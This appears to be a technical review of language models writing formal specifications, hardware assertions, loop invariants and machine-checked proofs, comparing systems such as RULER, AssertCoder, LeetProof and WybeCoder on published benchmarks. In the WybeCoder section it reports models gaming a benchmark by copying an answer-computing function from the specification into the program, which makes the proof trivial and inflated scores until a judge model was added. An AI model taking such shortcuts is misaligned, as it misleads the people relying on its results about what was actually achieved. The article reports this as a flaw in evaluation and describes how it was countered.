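Across the three models, 185 of the 2,709 attempts ended with Frama-C verifying a wrong program. Wang and colleagues automatically classified the specifications from these attempts by running contest tests while checking each specification's conditions. They labelled 111 as following the faulty code and 74 as too weak. On a sample of 150 specifications, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The split between the two causes is therefore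 less certain than the total.

Programs without loops made up about a fifth of the incorrect programs but accounted for 127 of the 185 false passes. A bug copied into the specification causes a false pass only if the proof succeeds, and proofs about loops usually failed regardless of the specification.

A specification's failure was not good evidence that it was faithful either. Many specifications were not valid ACSL, and others failed because they were wrong or too complicated to classify. Only 676 attempts, about a quarter, produced a specification that Wang and colleagues classed as faithful. Their criterion is lenient, because a specification has to reject only a little over 40% of the wrong results in the tests and may reject any number of right ones. A postcondition that no result can satisfy could therefore qualify. Tests on concrete inputs can expose some of these faulty specifications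 before anyone attempts a proof.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, wrote syntactically valid ACSL for 80.5% of the wrong programs, compared with 54.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, but their rates of faithful specifications were close, at 26.0% and 24.6%. The true gap in faithfulness may be somewhat larger, because GPT-5.5 also wrote more specifications that the tests could not classify. In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) similarly found across 34 papers that models generally handled the syntax of formal languages well but struggled with meaning.

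Wang and colleagues tried to keep the two sources separate with RULER, a procedure in which the model first derives the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. It then sees the code, writes the full specification and revises it using Frama-C's error messages. After each round, a judge model decides whether to continue. Earlier tools of this kind stopped when verification succeeded, but RULER can also stop when verification fails, if the judge model rates the specification as faithful.

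Separating the stages achieved little without the revisions. The number of verified correct programs fell from 277 to 248 out of 1,500 attempts, and the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs went from 676 to 680. With revisions, these figures rose to 364 (24.27%) and 799 (29.49%). For GPT-5.5, however, revisions slightly reduced the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs, from 256 to 251, and its rate peaked after the first round of repair. After a failed proof, the judge has to decide whether the program is correct, which is the problem that verification was supposed to solve. Changing the specification makes sense if the program is correct, but if the program is wrong, the proof should fail, and further changes can bring the specification closer to the buggy behaviour.

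### HoarePrompt, which reasons in prose

HoarePrompt borrows the idea of tracking what is true at each point of a program, but does so entirely in ordinary language. A model describes the program's state after each step, adds these descriptions to the code as comments, and then judges whether the program meets the requirement, without any check on its reasoning.

Under Wang and colleagues' scoring, HoarePrompt had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and wrong programs) of 0.79 over the three models, compared with 0.27 for RULER with revisions. Guessing would give 0.5. RULER scored below that because, when Frama-C rejected a wrong program, Wang and colleagues counted it as a success only if the specification was also classed as faithful.

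A user who relies on the verifier's answer wants to know how many wrong programs it accepts. The next table shows this number, calculated from the published counts for the basic prompt. With that prompt, the model receives the requirement and the code and writes one specification. The last column assumes that half of the submitted programs are correct.

| Model | Method | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
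|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Specification and Frama-C | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | HoarePrompt | 60.5% | 20.2% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Specification and Frama-C | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | HoarePrompt | 78.5% | 24.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification and Frama-C | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | HoarePrompt | 87.5% | 6.4% | 93% |

Counted this way, the formal method accepts fewer wrong programs than HoarePrompt. But with all three models, it accepts so few correct ones that a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than HoarePrompt's unchecked verdict. The comparison is rough because HoarePrompt ran on only 557 of the programs. It was limited to those because it used about 46,000 to 59,000 tokens per program, compared with 7,000 to 13,000 for the basic prompt.

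The proof is still useful if somebody reads the specification. Once readers confirm that the postcondition matches the requirement, they can rely on the proof for the rest, whereas HoarePrompt leaves them a long prose argument to check. If nobody checks the specification, the proof adds little to the model's own assessment of the program.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these rates generalize. All three models ran with their thinking mode off, so they would probably do better in normal use. But contest problems are shorter and more precise than most industrial requirements, so the models may do worse on those.

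### From a PDF to a hardware assertion

Most work on writing specifications from tables and diagrams concerns hardware, where manuals contain many of both. The specification is usually a set of assertions, which are statements about how signals behave over clock cycles. For example, an assertion might require that an acknowledgement follow every request within two cycles.

Hardware engineers face the same choice between requirements and code. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that write assertions from the documents alone from tools that also read the design's code. Tools that use only the documents cannot copy bugs from the design, but they have trouble matching a document's terms to signals and clock cycles. Tools that also read the code get the signals right more easily, but they may turn a design error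 into an assertion.

AssertCoder, which Tian, Ci and colleagues (2025), in *AssertCoder*, built on the model GPT-4o, writes its assertions from documents alone. It works in four stages:

1. A layout program cuts the PDF into blocks. The model labels each block as text, table, formula or diagram, and by subject, such as timing or reset.
2. A separate prompt for each type turns the blocks into structured data. Tables become lists of fields, formulas become equations, and drawings of states and transitions become pseudocode. For a timing diagram, software first reads the labels, and the model then describes the signal changes in prose and in temporal logic. AssertCoder merges everything it has found about a signal into one record.
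3. From each record the model works out when the assertion applies, what must then happen and within how many cycles. It chooses a standard pattern and writes the assertion in SystemVerilog, a common hardware language.
4. A tool plants small bugs in the design to produce 100 to 300 faulty copies, called mutants. AssertCoder tests the assertions on them and asks the model for new ones to catch the mutants that got through.

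The second stage is where a picture becomes a logical statement, and mistakes there are hard to see. AssertCoder's own prompt for timing diagrams contains an example. In it, a signal called ien switches on an interrupt flag, irq_flag, and the prose version requires the flag to go high within one cycle and stay high for six. The temporal logic version is

ien ⇒ F[0:1] irq_flag ∧ G[0:5] irq_flag

F[0:1] means "at some point in cycles 0 to 1" and G[0:5] means "throughout cycles 0 to 5", so the G[0:5] part requires the flag to be high in cycle 0. A flag that rises in cycle 1 and stays high for six cycles satisfies the prose but violates the formula. F[0:1](G[0:5] irq_flag) would have matched the prose. A diagram also shows only one run, so somebody has to decide whether the six cycles are a requirement or just what happened in that run.

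Engineers reviewing the result may miss such errors, because timing diagrams are difficult for people too. *TD-Interpreter* (He, Kenbeek and colleagues, 2025) showed five engineers a diagram of a protocol they said they knew and asked why one transfer took longer than the others. Only one analysed it correctly.

### Scoring assertions with planted bugs

To score an assertion, Tian and colleagues count the mutants on which it fails. With detect(a, m) = 1 if assertion a fails on mutant m and 0 otherwise,

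Score(a) = detect(a, m₁) + … + detect(a, mₖ)

where k is the number of mutants. AssertCoder removes assertions that score 0. The mutation detection rate is the share of mutants on which at least one assertion fails.

An assertion that always fails would get the highest score. AssertCoder therefore also checks every assertion on the original design, and a person examines the failures to decide whether the assertion or the design is wrong. Tian and colleagues tested AssertCoder on an I2C bus controller, an AES encryption core and openMSP430, a small processor. AssertLLM is an earlier system that reads text and waveforms. Each cell gives the share of assertions that were functionally correct, followed by the mutation detection rate.

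| Design | AssertCoder | AssertLLM | GPT-4o with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2C controller | 88.0%, 84.3% | 82.0%, 79.8% | 19.6%, 41.0% |
| AES core | 88.1%, 87.2% | 78.5%, 81.5% | 19.9%, 38.5% |
| openMSP430 | 86.9%, 85.4% | 78.6%, 78.1% | 14.4%, 34.7% |

Tian and colleagues also report average scores per assertion of 0.59 to 0.63 for AssertCoder. Once the assertions scoring 0 are removed, every remaining one scores at least 1, so their formula cannot produce these averages. The detection rate is easier to interpret, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, it depends on how well the planted bugs represent real ones, and it does not show that an assertion matches the document.

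The structured procedure clearly helped, since GPT-4o with a plain prompt did very badly. Removing the step-by-step reasoning caused the largest drop in the number of correct assertions, and removing the feedback from mutants lowered the detection rate on all three designs. Tian and colleagues did not run AssertCoder without the diagrams, so their results don't show how much the diagrams contributed.

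### Blanking out the diagram

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on a related task in *From Mirage to Grounding*. They gave eight models a circuit diagram and a header naming the circuit's inputs and outputs, and asked for the circuit's code in Verilog, another hardware language. Then they replaced the diagram with a blank image. In a second version of the test, they replaced every name in the header and the diagram with a neutral label such as val_0, which left the circuit itself unchanged. The table shows how often code from the four proprietary models passed its tests on 167 circuits.

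| Model | Original names, diagram | Original names, blank | Neutral names, diagram | Neutral names, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 47.9% | 24.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| MiMo-v2-omni | 37.7% | 41.3% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 63.5% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

With the original names, none of the eight models did worse without the diagram, because models could tell what a circuit did from the names. One circuit had outputs called sum and cout ("carry out"), which is enough to identify a circuit that adds two bits. With neutral names, the diagram helped seven of the eight models, but their scores were much lower.

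Yang and colleagues estimate that models actually used the diagram on about 8–9% of the circuits, the average share they solved with it but not without it. The share varied widely between models. With neutral names, GPT-5.4 solved 18.6% of the circuits only with the diagram and 0.6% only without it, so it was using some of the diagrams. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more circuits without the diagram than with it.

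Training can reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 4 billion parameters on a mixture of original and neutral names, then trained it to refuse when the diagram was blank or did not match the header. The resulting model, VeriGround, solved 46.1% of the circuits with original names and 42.5% with neutral ones, and it refused at least 92% of the blank images. The same program drew all the training and test diagrams, so performance on scanned or hand-drawn diagrams could be lower.

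Claims that diagrams help are hard to interpret without controls such as blank-image tests. The system in *CIRCUITWEAVE* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extracts one record from the text and another from the diagram, marks conflicts and omissions, and writes code from the combined record. Adding the diagram raised its first-attempt success rate from 38.1% to 46.6% on one benchmark and from 38% to 40% on another. But a model had drawn those diagrams from the same text, so they added no independent information, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that without blank-image tests the gain does not show that their model read them. Marking conflicts is still useful, because a person can then settle disagreements between text and diagram that a single prompt would hide.

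An assertion writer could take the same shortcut by inferring a familiar rule from signal names such as request and acknowledge, whatever the diagram shows. The rule will often be right, but it is most likely to be wrong where a design departs from convention, which is where the document matters most.

### From a diagram to a checked proof

AssertCoder's assertions go to a model checker, SymbiYosys, rather than a proof kernel. A model checker searches the states a design can reach for a run that breaks the assertion. Users have to trust its answer, as they do with the SMT solver in Dafny. A kernel can also check hardware proofs. *Rtl2lean* (2026) describes a tool that translates SystemVerilog into Lean and produced 403 kernel-checked theorems about six designs, but the tool starts from code and doesn't use diagrams.

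No published system appears to turn a diagram into a kernel-checked proof about software, but separate projects do parts of this. *MATP-BENCH* (2025) tests whether models can turn text and a diagram into a Lean theorem and prove it, but the problems are mathematical. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026) verifies industrial control programs that engineers draw as diagrams, but it reads them from a structured file instead of an image and uses a model checker rather than a proof kernel. The system in *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026) builds software from text and pictures, but relies on tests rather than proofs. According to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), models that read images of software diagrams typically output a structured text version of the same diagram.

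The nearest equivalent for software, *3DGen* (2024), uses AI to turn written standards for internet data formats into specifications. An existing tool then turns each specification into C code that provably reads exactly the specified format. The proofs are in F\*, so they rely on a solver. An earlier team had spent 18 months on about 5,000 lines of such specifications, so this approach could save a lot of time. But someone still has to compare each specification with the standard.

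## Testing a specification before any proof is attempted

Software can do part of that comparison by trying a specification on examples. In the summation program, the right result for n = 4 is 6. A specification is too strong if it rejects a right answer and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. The postcondition s ≥ 0 is too weak because it also accepts 7 for n = 4. The postcondition "s = n(n − 1)/2 and s > 0" is too strong because the right answer for n = 1 is 0. The postcondition s > 0 is both too weak and too strong because it accepts 7 for n = 4 and rejects 0 for n = 1.

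Feng and colleagues, whose LeetProof system tests specifications before it writes any code, define the two faults formally. Let O(i) be the set of right answers for an input i, and let post(i, o) mean that the postcondition accepts the output o for that input. A good postcondition meets two conditions for every input i:

- It is not too strong: post(i, o) is true for every o in O(i).
- It is not too weak: post(i, o) is false for every o outside O(i).

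A test case usually pairs an input with one right answer, ô. That is not enough to check for weakness, because some other output might also be right. But many tasks have only one right answer for each input. O(i) then contains only ô, so "outside O(i)" means "different from ô", and the condition on weakness becomes

for every o ≠ ô, post(i, o) is false.

In other words, ô must be the only output that the postcondition accepts. Checking this takes only the specification and the test case.

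Preconditions can also be too strong or too weak. A precondition that is too strong excludes inputs the user cares about, and if it excludes every input, any program meets the specification. If it is too weak, it admits inputs the program was never meant to handle. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym*, the input rectangles are guaranteed to share a point, with at most one exception. Two models left this guarantee out of the precondition, which made it impossible to prove a correct program correct.

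A failed proof can reveal that a specification is too strong. The benchmark in *Vero* (2026) accepts a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a given specification. But a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so a successful proof does not reveal the fault.

### Three checks for each test case

LeetProof asks a language model for a specification and about ten test cases, some from the task description and some invented. The draft has to pass Lean's type checker, and a model acting as a judge then reviews it. After that, LeetProof generates three checks for each test case:

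1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The intended output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

LeetProof tests these statements instead of trying to prove them. It uses Plausible, a Lean library for property-based testing, to look for counterexamples among many random values. If Plausible finds one, the model revises the specification or the test. Otherwise the pipeline moves on to writing the program.

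Feng and colleagues illustrate the checks with an exercise from the website LeetCode. The program must decide whether an array could be made by sorting numbers in ascending order and then rotating them, which means moving some from the front to the back. The specification counts drops, the places where an element is larger than the next one, treating the first element as the one after the last. An array is sorted and rotated if it has at most one drop. The array [4, 1, 2, 3] has one drop, from 4 to 1, while [1, 3, 2, 4] has two, from 3 to 2 and from 4 back to 1.

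One draft required the array to have more than one element and had this postcondition:

if the result is true, then the array is sorted and rotated.

The test input was [1, 2, 3], with the intended output true. The array has three elements, so the input satisfies the precondition. It has one drop, from 3 back to 1, so the intended output satisfies the postcondition. The postcondition requires nothing when the result is false, so it also accepts false, the only other possible output, and the third check fails. A program that always returned false would meet this specification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the postcondition fixes the problem.

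Whether the checks catch an error depends on the test. For [1, 3, 2, 4], the intended output is false and the faulty postcondition rejects true, so all three checks would have passed. The draft's precondition also wrongly excluded arrays with one element or none. The test on [1, 2, 3] could not reveal this, but a test on a one-element array would have failed the first check.

### Searching for wrong outputs

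A Boolean result has only one alternative, but a number, string or list has too many to try them all. LeetProof first tries random outputs and then makes small changes, called mutations, to the intended output. A mutation flips a Boolean, shifts a number by a small amount, or changes, inserts or deletes one element in a list or string.

A defect in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, shows why it helps to test a specification on mutations, which are small changes to a right answer. The task is to write a number in binary with "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification removes the ends and turns each remaining character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so "/", whose code is one below that of "0", also counts as the digit 0. For the input 0, the specification therefore accepts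 "db/db" as well as "db0db". Feng and Sergey (2026) explain in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that a random string would almost never start and end with "db", whereas changing one character of the right answer soon exposes the fault.

Statements with "there exists" need different treatment. A single failing value refutes a claim about all values, but it does not refute a claim that some value works, since another one might. Such claims also appear when a tester rewrites an implication. For example, "if no element is negative, the sum is not negative" is equivalent to

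some index i has a negative element, or the sum is not negative.

An array's size limits its indices. LeetProof looks for such limits in the statement, has Lean prove that they hold, and then tries every value within them. For an array of three elements, it tries i = 0, 1 and 2. If it finds no limit, this method does not help.

### Proving the tests instead of running them

LeetProof's checks build on symbolic specification testing, which Lahiri (2024) proposed for Dafny in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. The tester replaces a method's body with a command that returns the intended output for one input, then runs Dafny to check whether it can prove the postcondition. The tester repeats this with up to five mutated outputs, for which the proof should fail. No part of the specification has to run, so the technique also works for specifications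 that a computer cannot execute.

One of Lahiri's examples asks for the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is [4, 5]. Human reviewers had labelled the specification strong, but it required only that every element of the result be in both arrays, so Dafny also accepted [4]. The specification rejected 60% of the mutated outputs. Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. It also found mistakes in the tests, including one that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

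A proof can fail even when the specification accepts the output, because the solver may stop without reaching an answer. Lahiri argues that a failed proof is likely to mean rejection if Dafny has already proved the same statement for the right output, since only one value has changed. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which also mutates outputs, does not accept a failed proof as sufficient evidence of rejection.

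In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) write short programs that call a verified function on a concrete input, and then prove from the function's specification alone that the answer is right. They had AI agents write such tests for a verified library of textbook algorithms. The tests exposed gaps in the specifications of 8 algorithms, while those of the other 44 seemed precise enough. In one case, the specification for adding an entry to a hash table allowed the function to report failure every time, even when the table had free space.

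Feng and colleagues tried symbolic testing in Lean and found it too resource-intensive, because solvers can settle a smaller share of the conditions there. According to Feng and Sergey, a budget that covers dozens of these tests in Dafny covers only three or four in Lean.

### LeetProof's specifications on VERINA

To measure how well LeetProof captures a task's meaning, Feng and colleagues compared its specifications with the reference specifications in VERINA. They left out one of the 189 problems because its data structure prevented automatic comparison. For the rest, they used Aristotle, an AI prover for Lean, to try to prove that the preconditions were equivalent and that the postconditions agreed wherever the precondition held. When Aristotle found no proof, they compared the specifications by hand.

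| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| The reference itself is faulty | 16 |
| The precondition differs but is acceptable | 14 |
| The task description is ambiguous | 3 |
| The postcondition is stricter than the task | 2 |
| The specification is wrong | 3 |
| Total | 188 |

Feng and colleagues count the first four groups as correct or defensible and report a total of 169, or 89.9%. That total omits the 14 problems with different preconditions, so the four groups add up to 183, or 97.3%. The paper's headline accuracy of 97.4% matches the larger total apart from rounding.

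Only the 150 equivalent specifications, 79.8% of the total, match the reference without needing anyone's judgment. Testing also contributed little to the result, catching two of the seven wrong or overly strict specifications that the judge model had let through. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the model that wrote the specifications. That model may have seen VERINA during training. Feng and colleagues mention this risk when explaining why they built a new benchmark for their later experiments.

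### Defects in published benchmarks

Testing found much more when Feng and colleagues applied it to the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, using the benchmarks' own test cases.

| Benchmark | Too weak | Otherwise incorrect | Bug in the reference program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 of 189 (8.5%) |
| CLEVER | 16 | 1 (possibly) | 1 | 18 of 161 (11.2%) |

The rate for CLEVER is too low because it counts specifications that were not tested. Feng and Sergey tested only the 104 that converted cleanly into a separate precondition and postcondition, so the 17 specification defects are 16.3% of those tested.

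One VERINA task asks for the last position of a value in a sorted array, or −1 if the value is absent. The specification constrains results of −1 and results of 0 or more, but not results below −1, so it always accepts −2. It also accepts position 0 when the array is empty and the value is 0. Position 0 is past the end of an empty array, so Lean returns the default integer, 0, which equals the value being searched for. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's size fixes both faults.

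Testing found 13 of the VERINA issues in 9 minutes on a laptop, while using Aristotle to compare specifications took about 8 hours. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, since Aristotle was in heavy demand. The comparison also needs a second specification, but it helped find three issues that testing had missed.

A later audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), found far more defects in CLEVER. It gave all 161 tasks to three AI agents, which wrote their own specifications, tried to prove them equivalent to the references, and explained any mismatch. The audit judged 80 reference specifications faulty, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. The 80 include 14 of the 17 specification defects that Feng and colleagues reported. Testing had therefore found fewer than a fifth of the faults, though it never ran on 57 of the specifications.

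Attempting proofs would not have been a good substitute for testing. Sosso and colleagues also asked the agents to write programs for the reference specifications and prove them correct, but these attempts exposed only about half of the flawed references. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proved a program correct for 34 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification or helper definition. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks where the fault appeared to weaken the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64.

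### What the tests can miss

In LeetProof, a model writes both the specification and the test cases, so one misreading can affect both. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps only the numbers that appeared once. If the model uses the wrong reading in both the specification and the tests, all three checks pass. Something similar happened with the three wrong specifications for VERINA, which put limits on the output that were not in the task. The generated tests happened to stay within those limits.

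Swamy and Lahiri suggest having one agent write the tests and another write the specification without seeing them. This should stop a model from fitting the specification to the tests, but both agents could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The user can settle the ambiguity. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user whether a proposed answer is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but approving a few examples is much easier than reading a formal specification.

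The check for other outputs fails when a task has several right answers. If the order of shared elements does not matter, [5, 4] is as good as [4, 5], but LeetProof would report a correct specification as too weak. The model may then add a rule that the task does not require, such as a way to break ties. A preference for single answers made two of the VERINA specifications too strict. Feng and Sergey suggest letting the user define when two outputs count as equivalent, for example when they differ only in order, and then checking that all accepted outputs are equivalent to each other.

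Even with correct tests and a single right answer, passing only means that the search found no counterexample. In another example from *Verus-SpecGym*, the task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that ruled out only pairs of even numbers. It rejects (2, 4) but accepts (3, 6), so tests whose wrong answers contained only even pairs would not have revealed the mistake. The checks also cannot catch a specification that describes the algorithm instead of the task, such as "the result is what merge sort returns".

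A failed test does not prove that a specification is wrong either, because the testing software can be at fault. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined tests of model-written specifications on VERINA and found 469 that had not passed. In 357 of these cases, the testing software had reported an error of its own. In the other 112, there was not enough evidence to show that the specification was wrong.

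### What a reviewer should still read

*VeriContest* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,006 competitive programming problems for Verus and reports corrections to 132 specifications. Automatic tests of the postconditions found 60 of the errors, and human reviewers found the other 72. Two experts found 14 of those 72 in a separate review of preconditions, and another 13 were in postconditions that the testing tool could not turn into runnable tests. The tests might have caught some of the remaining 45 if the reviewers had not.

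Preconditions need careful reading because LeetProof's checks show only that a precondition admits the test inputs. An overly strong precondition is caught only if a test uses an input it wrongly excludes, and none of the three checks tests for inputs it should have excluded. A reviewer should ask which inputs the program will receive, including empty and very small ones, and whether the precondition allows them.

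The test cases are also worth checking, especially those with empty inputs or ties, or where the task has more than one plausible reading. A reviewer who doesn't know Lean can tell whether the answer should be [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. If no test covers such a case, the reviewer can add one and run the checks again.

Someone who does know the formal language should then read the postcondition and every definition it uses. Of the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER, 48 expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 of them, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". If P is the condition that the input is valid, "P and Q" is false for every invalid input, so no program can meet the specification for those inputs. Another 12 lacked parentheses, which changed what a condition applied to. But 21 of the 80 misstated the task itself, for example by confusing the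 median of a list with the midpoint between its smallest and largest values. To catch that kind of error, the reviewer also has to compare the specification with the original request.

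## Producing the program, its invariants and its proof

Once the specification is settled, a model still has to write a program, its loop invariants and a proof. Since the checker rejects mistakes in any of these, the important measures at this stage are how often a system finishes and how many resources it uses.

### Writing and testing the program

LeetProof, the system from Feng and colleagues, writes its programs in Velvet. For the exercise on sorted and rotated arrays, the specification allows at most one drop, a place where an element is larger than the next one. The model wrote a program that counts the drops:

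```
n := size of nums
if n ≤ 1 then return true
drops := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    a := nums[i]
    b := nums[(i + 1) mod n]
    if b < a then drops := drops + 1
    i := i + 1
return (drops ≤ 1)
```

For [4, 1, 2, 3], the first pass finds the drop from 4 to 1. The last pass compares 3 with the first element, 4, and finds no drop. The count ends at 1 and the program returns true.

Because Velvet programs can run, LeetProof tests this one before trying to prove anything. It generates random arrays that satisfy the precondition, checks each result against the postcondition, and sends any failure back to the model. A second model, used as a judge, checks for common problems such as a program written in Lean's functional style, without loops, which would skip the search for invariants.

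### Finding the invariants

The model then proposes invariants. The main one here is that drops equals the number of positions k below i where nums[(k + 1) mod n] < nums[k]. Others are i ≤ n and n > 0. For the termination proof, the model gives n − i as the quantity that decreases.

LeetProof can refute a bad invariant by running the program and checking every invariant on entry to the loop and after each pass. For example, if the model had written that `drops` is less than the number of such positions, the check would fail before the first pass, when both numbers are 0. LeetProof would then report to the model which invariant failed and on what input.

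Running the program cannot expose an invariant that is true but too weak, such as s = i(i − 1)/2 without i ≤ n in the summation program. LeetProof therefore also generates the verification conditions, proves what it can automatically, and searches for counterexamples to the rest. These counterexamples can be values that no run reaches, though a random search may miss them. The model then reads the remaining conditions and revises the invariants if it judges any condition unprovable.

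An AI prover could do this filtering by attempting proofs instead but, as with specifications, Feng and colleagues found testing far cheaper.

### Proving what automation leaves

Velvet generates 18 verification conditions for the array program, and solvers and Lean's own tactics prove 14 of them. One of the four they cannot prove concerns the end of the loop and needs a step that a person would hardly notice. The invariant gives a count of drops, and the program returns true if that count is at most 1, while the specification requires any two drops to be at the same position. The proof has to connect these two conditions, using the fact that a set with at most one member cannot contain two different ones.

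A language model searches Mathlib for useful facts and tries to prove each leftover condition directly in Lean. If that fails, it splits the condition into lemmas and treats each lemma the same way, until the proof is complete or the budget runs out. LeetProof can also pass hard conditions to Aristotle.

### Fifty problems at five dollars each

Feng and colleagues compared this procedure with a simpler one, in which the model writes a Lean program and its proof directly. Both used GPT-5.2, the same specifications and a budget of $5 per problem for writing and proving the program. The 50 problems came from LeetCode and were weighted towards algorithms that step through arrays by index. The team had used 15 of them while developing LeetProof, so the other 35 are the fairer test.

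| Outcome | LeetProof, 15 development | Direct Lean, 15 development | LeetProof, 35 evaluation | Direct Lean, 35 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully proved | 5 | 1 | 23 | 16 |
| Program written, proof unfinished | 7 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| No acceptable program | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

LeetProof fully proved 28 of the 50 problems, and direct Lean fully proved 17. Both proved 13 of the same problems, LeetProof alone proved another 15, and direct Lean alone proved another four.

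One of those four problems is to reverse only the letters in a string, leaving other characters in place. The direct version used a short recursive function that skips the other characters. LeetProof's version moved two indices inward from the ends of the string, which required a complicated invariant. Velvet users can switch to plain Lean for such problems.

With Claude Opus 4.6, LeetProof finished 10 of 25 problems drawn at random from the 50, and direct Lean finished 7. A difference of three problems is weak evidence on its own, though it is in the same direction. Opus costs more per token, so $5 bought fewer attempts.

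An unfinished proof might mean that the program is wrong. To check, Feng and colleagues gave the unfinished proofs to Aristotle, outside the $5 budget. Aristotle completed all 18 of LeetProof's, so those programs and invariants were correct. It also completed 23 of the 30 direct Lean proofs. This raises LeetProof's total to 46 out of 50 and the direct Lean total to 40, which narrows the gap.

Feng and colleagues argue that LeetProof's conditions are also easier to prove, because Aristotle failed on seven of the direct Lean proofs. LeetProof had fully proved one of those seven problems by itself, and Aristotle completed LeetProof's version of four more. LeetProof never produced an acceptable program for the other two, so the argument rests on five problems. The case that LeetProof costs less is stronger, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may weaken with larger budgets or better provers.

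### Revising the program and the proof together

LeetProof tries to settle the program and its invariants before the main proof begins. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise both when a proof fails. The system, which also uses Velvet, is named after Edsger Wybe Dijkstra, who argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together.

WybeCoder starts from a fixed specification and repeats the following steps:

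1. A model writes a program with invariants, and Velvet generates the verification conditions.
2. The solver cvc5 proves what it can. Separate agents work on the remaining conditions in parallel.
3. Each agent returns a proof, gives up, or reports that its condition is unprovable and requests a change to the program or its invariants.
4. If every condition has a proof, WybeCoder assembles the full proof. If any agent has requested a change, a model rewrites the program and the cycle starts again.

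An agent can request a change to the invariants only when its own proof needs one. They have to become stronger if it lacks a fact, and weaker if it has to prove something false. In the paper's opening example, a loop adds up the elements of an array, and its first invariant is that s is the sum of the first i elements. After some conditions fail, WybeCoder adds that i is at most the array's size, much like the clause i ≤ n in the summation program.

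A rewrite changes the conditions to be proved, so it could waste all the finished proofs. WybeCoder avoids much of this by naming every invariant and deriving each condition's name from it. If an invariant is called h_count, the condition that each pass of the loop preserves it is always called h_count.loop. After a rewrite, WybeCoder tries the old proof of h_count.loop on the new condition of that name.

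Gloeckle and colleagues compared this method, which uses separate agents, with a single agent that writes everything and reads Lean's error messages. The single agent had 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each. The separate-agent method could use up to 128 agents with eight turns each, twice as many turns in total. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | VERINA, single agent | VERINA, separate agents | CLEVER, single agent | CLEVER, separate agents |
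|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The best results, 74% on VERINA and 62% on CLEVER, came from the single agent. Only Gemini did better with separate agents, and only slightly. The VERINA figures also include proofs that a specification is impossible to meet. Opus found 12 of these, so it wrote a program and proved it correct for about 68% of the tasks.

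The scores depend on a rule against shortcuts. Some VERINA specifications contain a function that already computes the answer. A model can copy that function into the program, which makes the proof trivial. In an early experiment, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of VERINA with such shortcuts allowed. The rate fell to 51.9% after Gloeckle and colleagues added a judge model that lets programs use Lean's ready-made functions only for steps that take constant time. An error by this judge would distort the score but could not make a false proof pass.

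Separate agents were more useful on a long proof. With Opus, they verified heapsort, a sorting algorithm often used as a hard example in verification. This took 357 agents, and the researchers first had to divide the algorithm into three procedures and specify each one. With the same help on quicksort and mergesort, WybeCoder proved two of the three procedures for each algorithm, but not the hardest.

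### EasyProver's search for a proof

EasyProver takes a Lean file that is complete except for the proof of one theorem, and searches for that proof without changing the program. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built it around Claude Fable 5, which they did not train further (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026).

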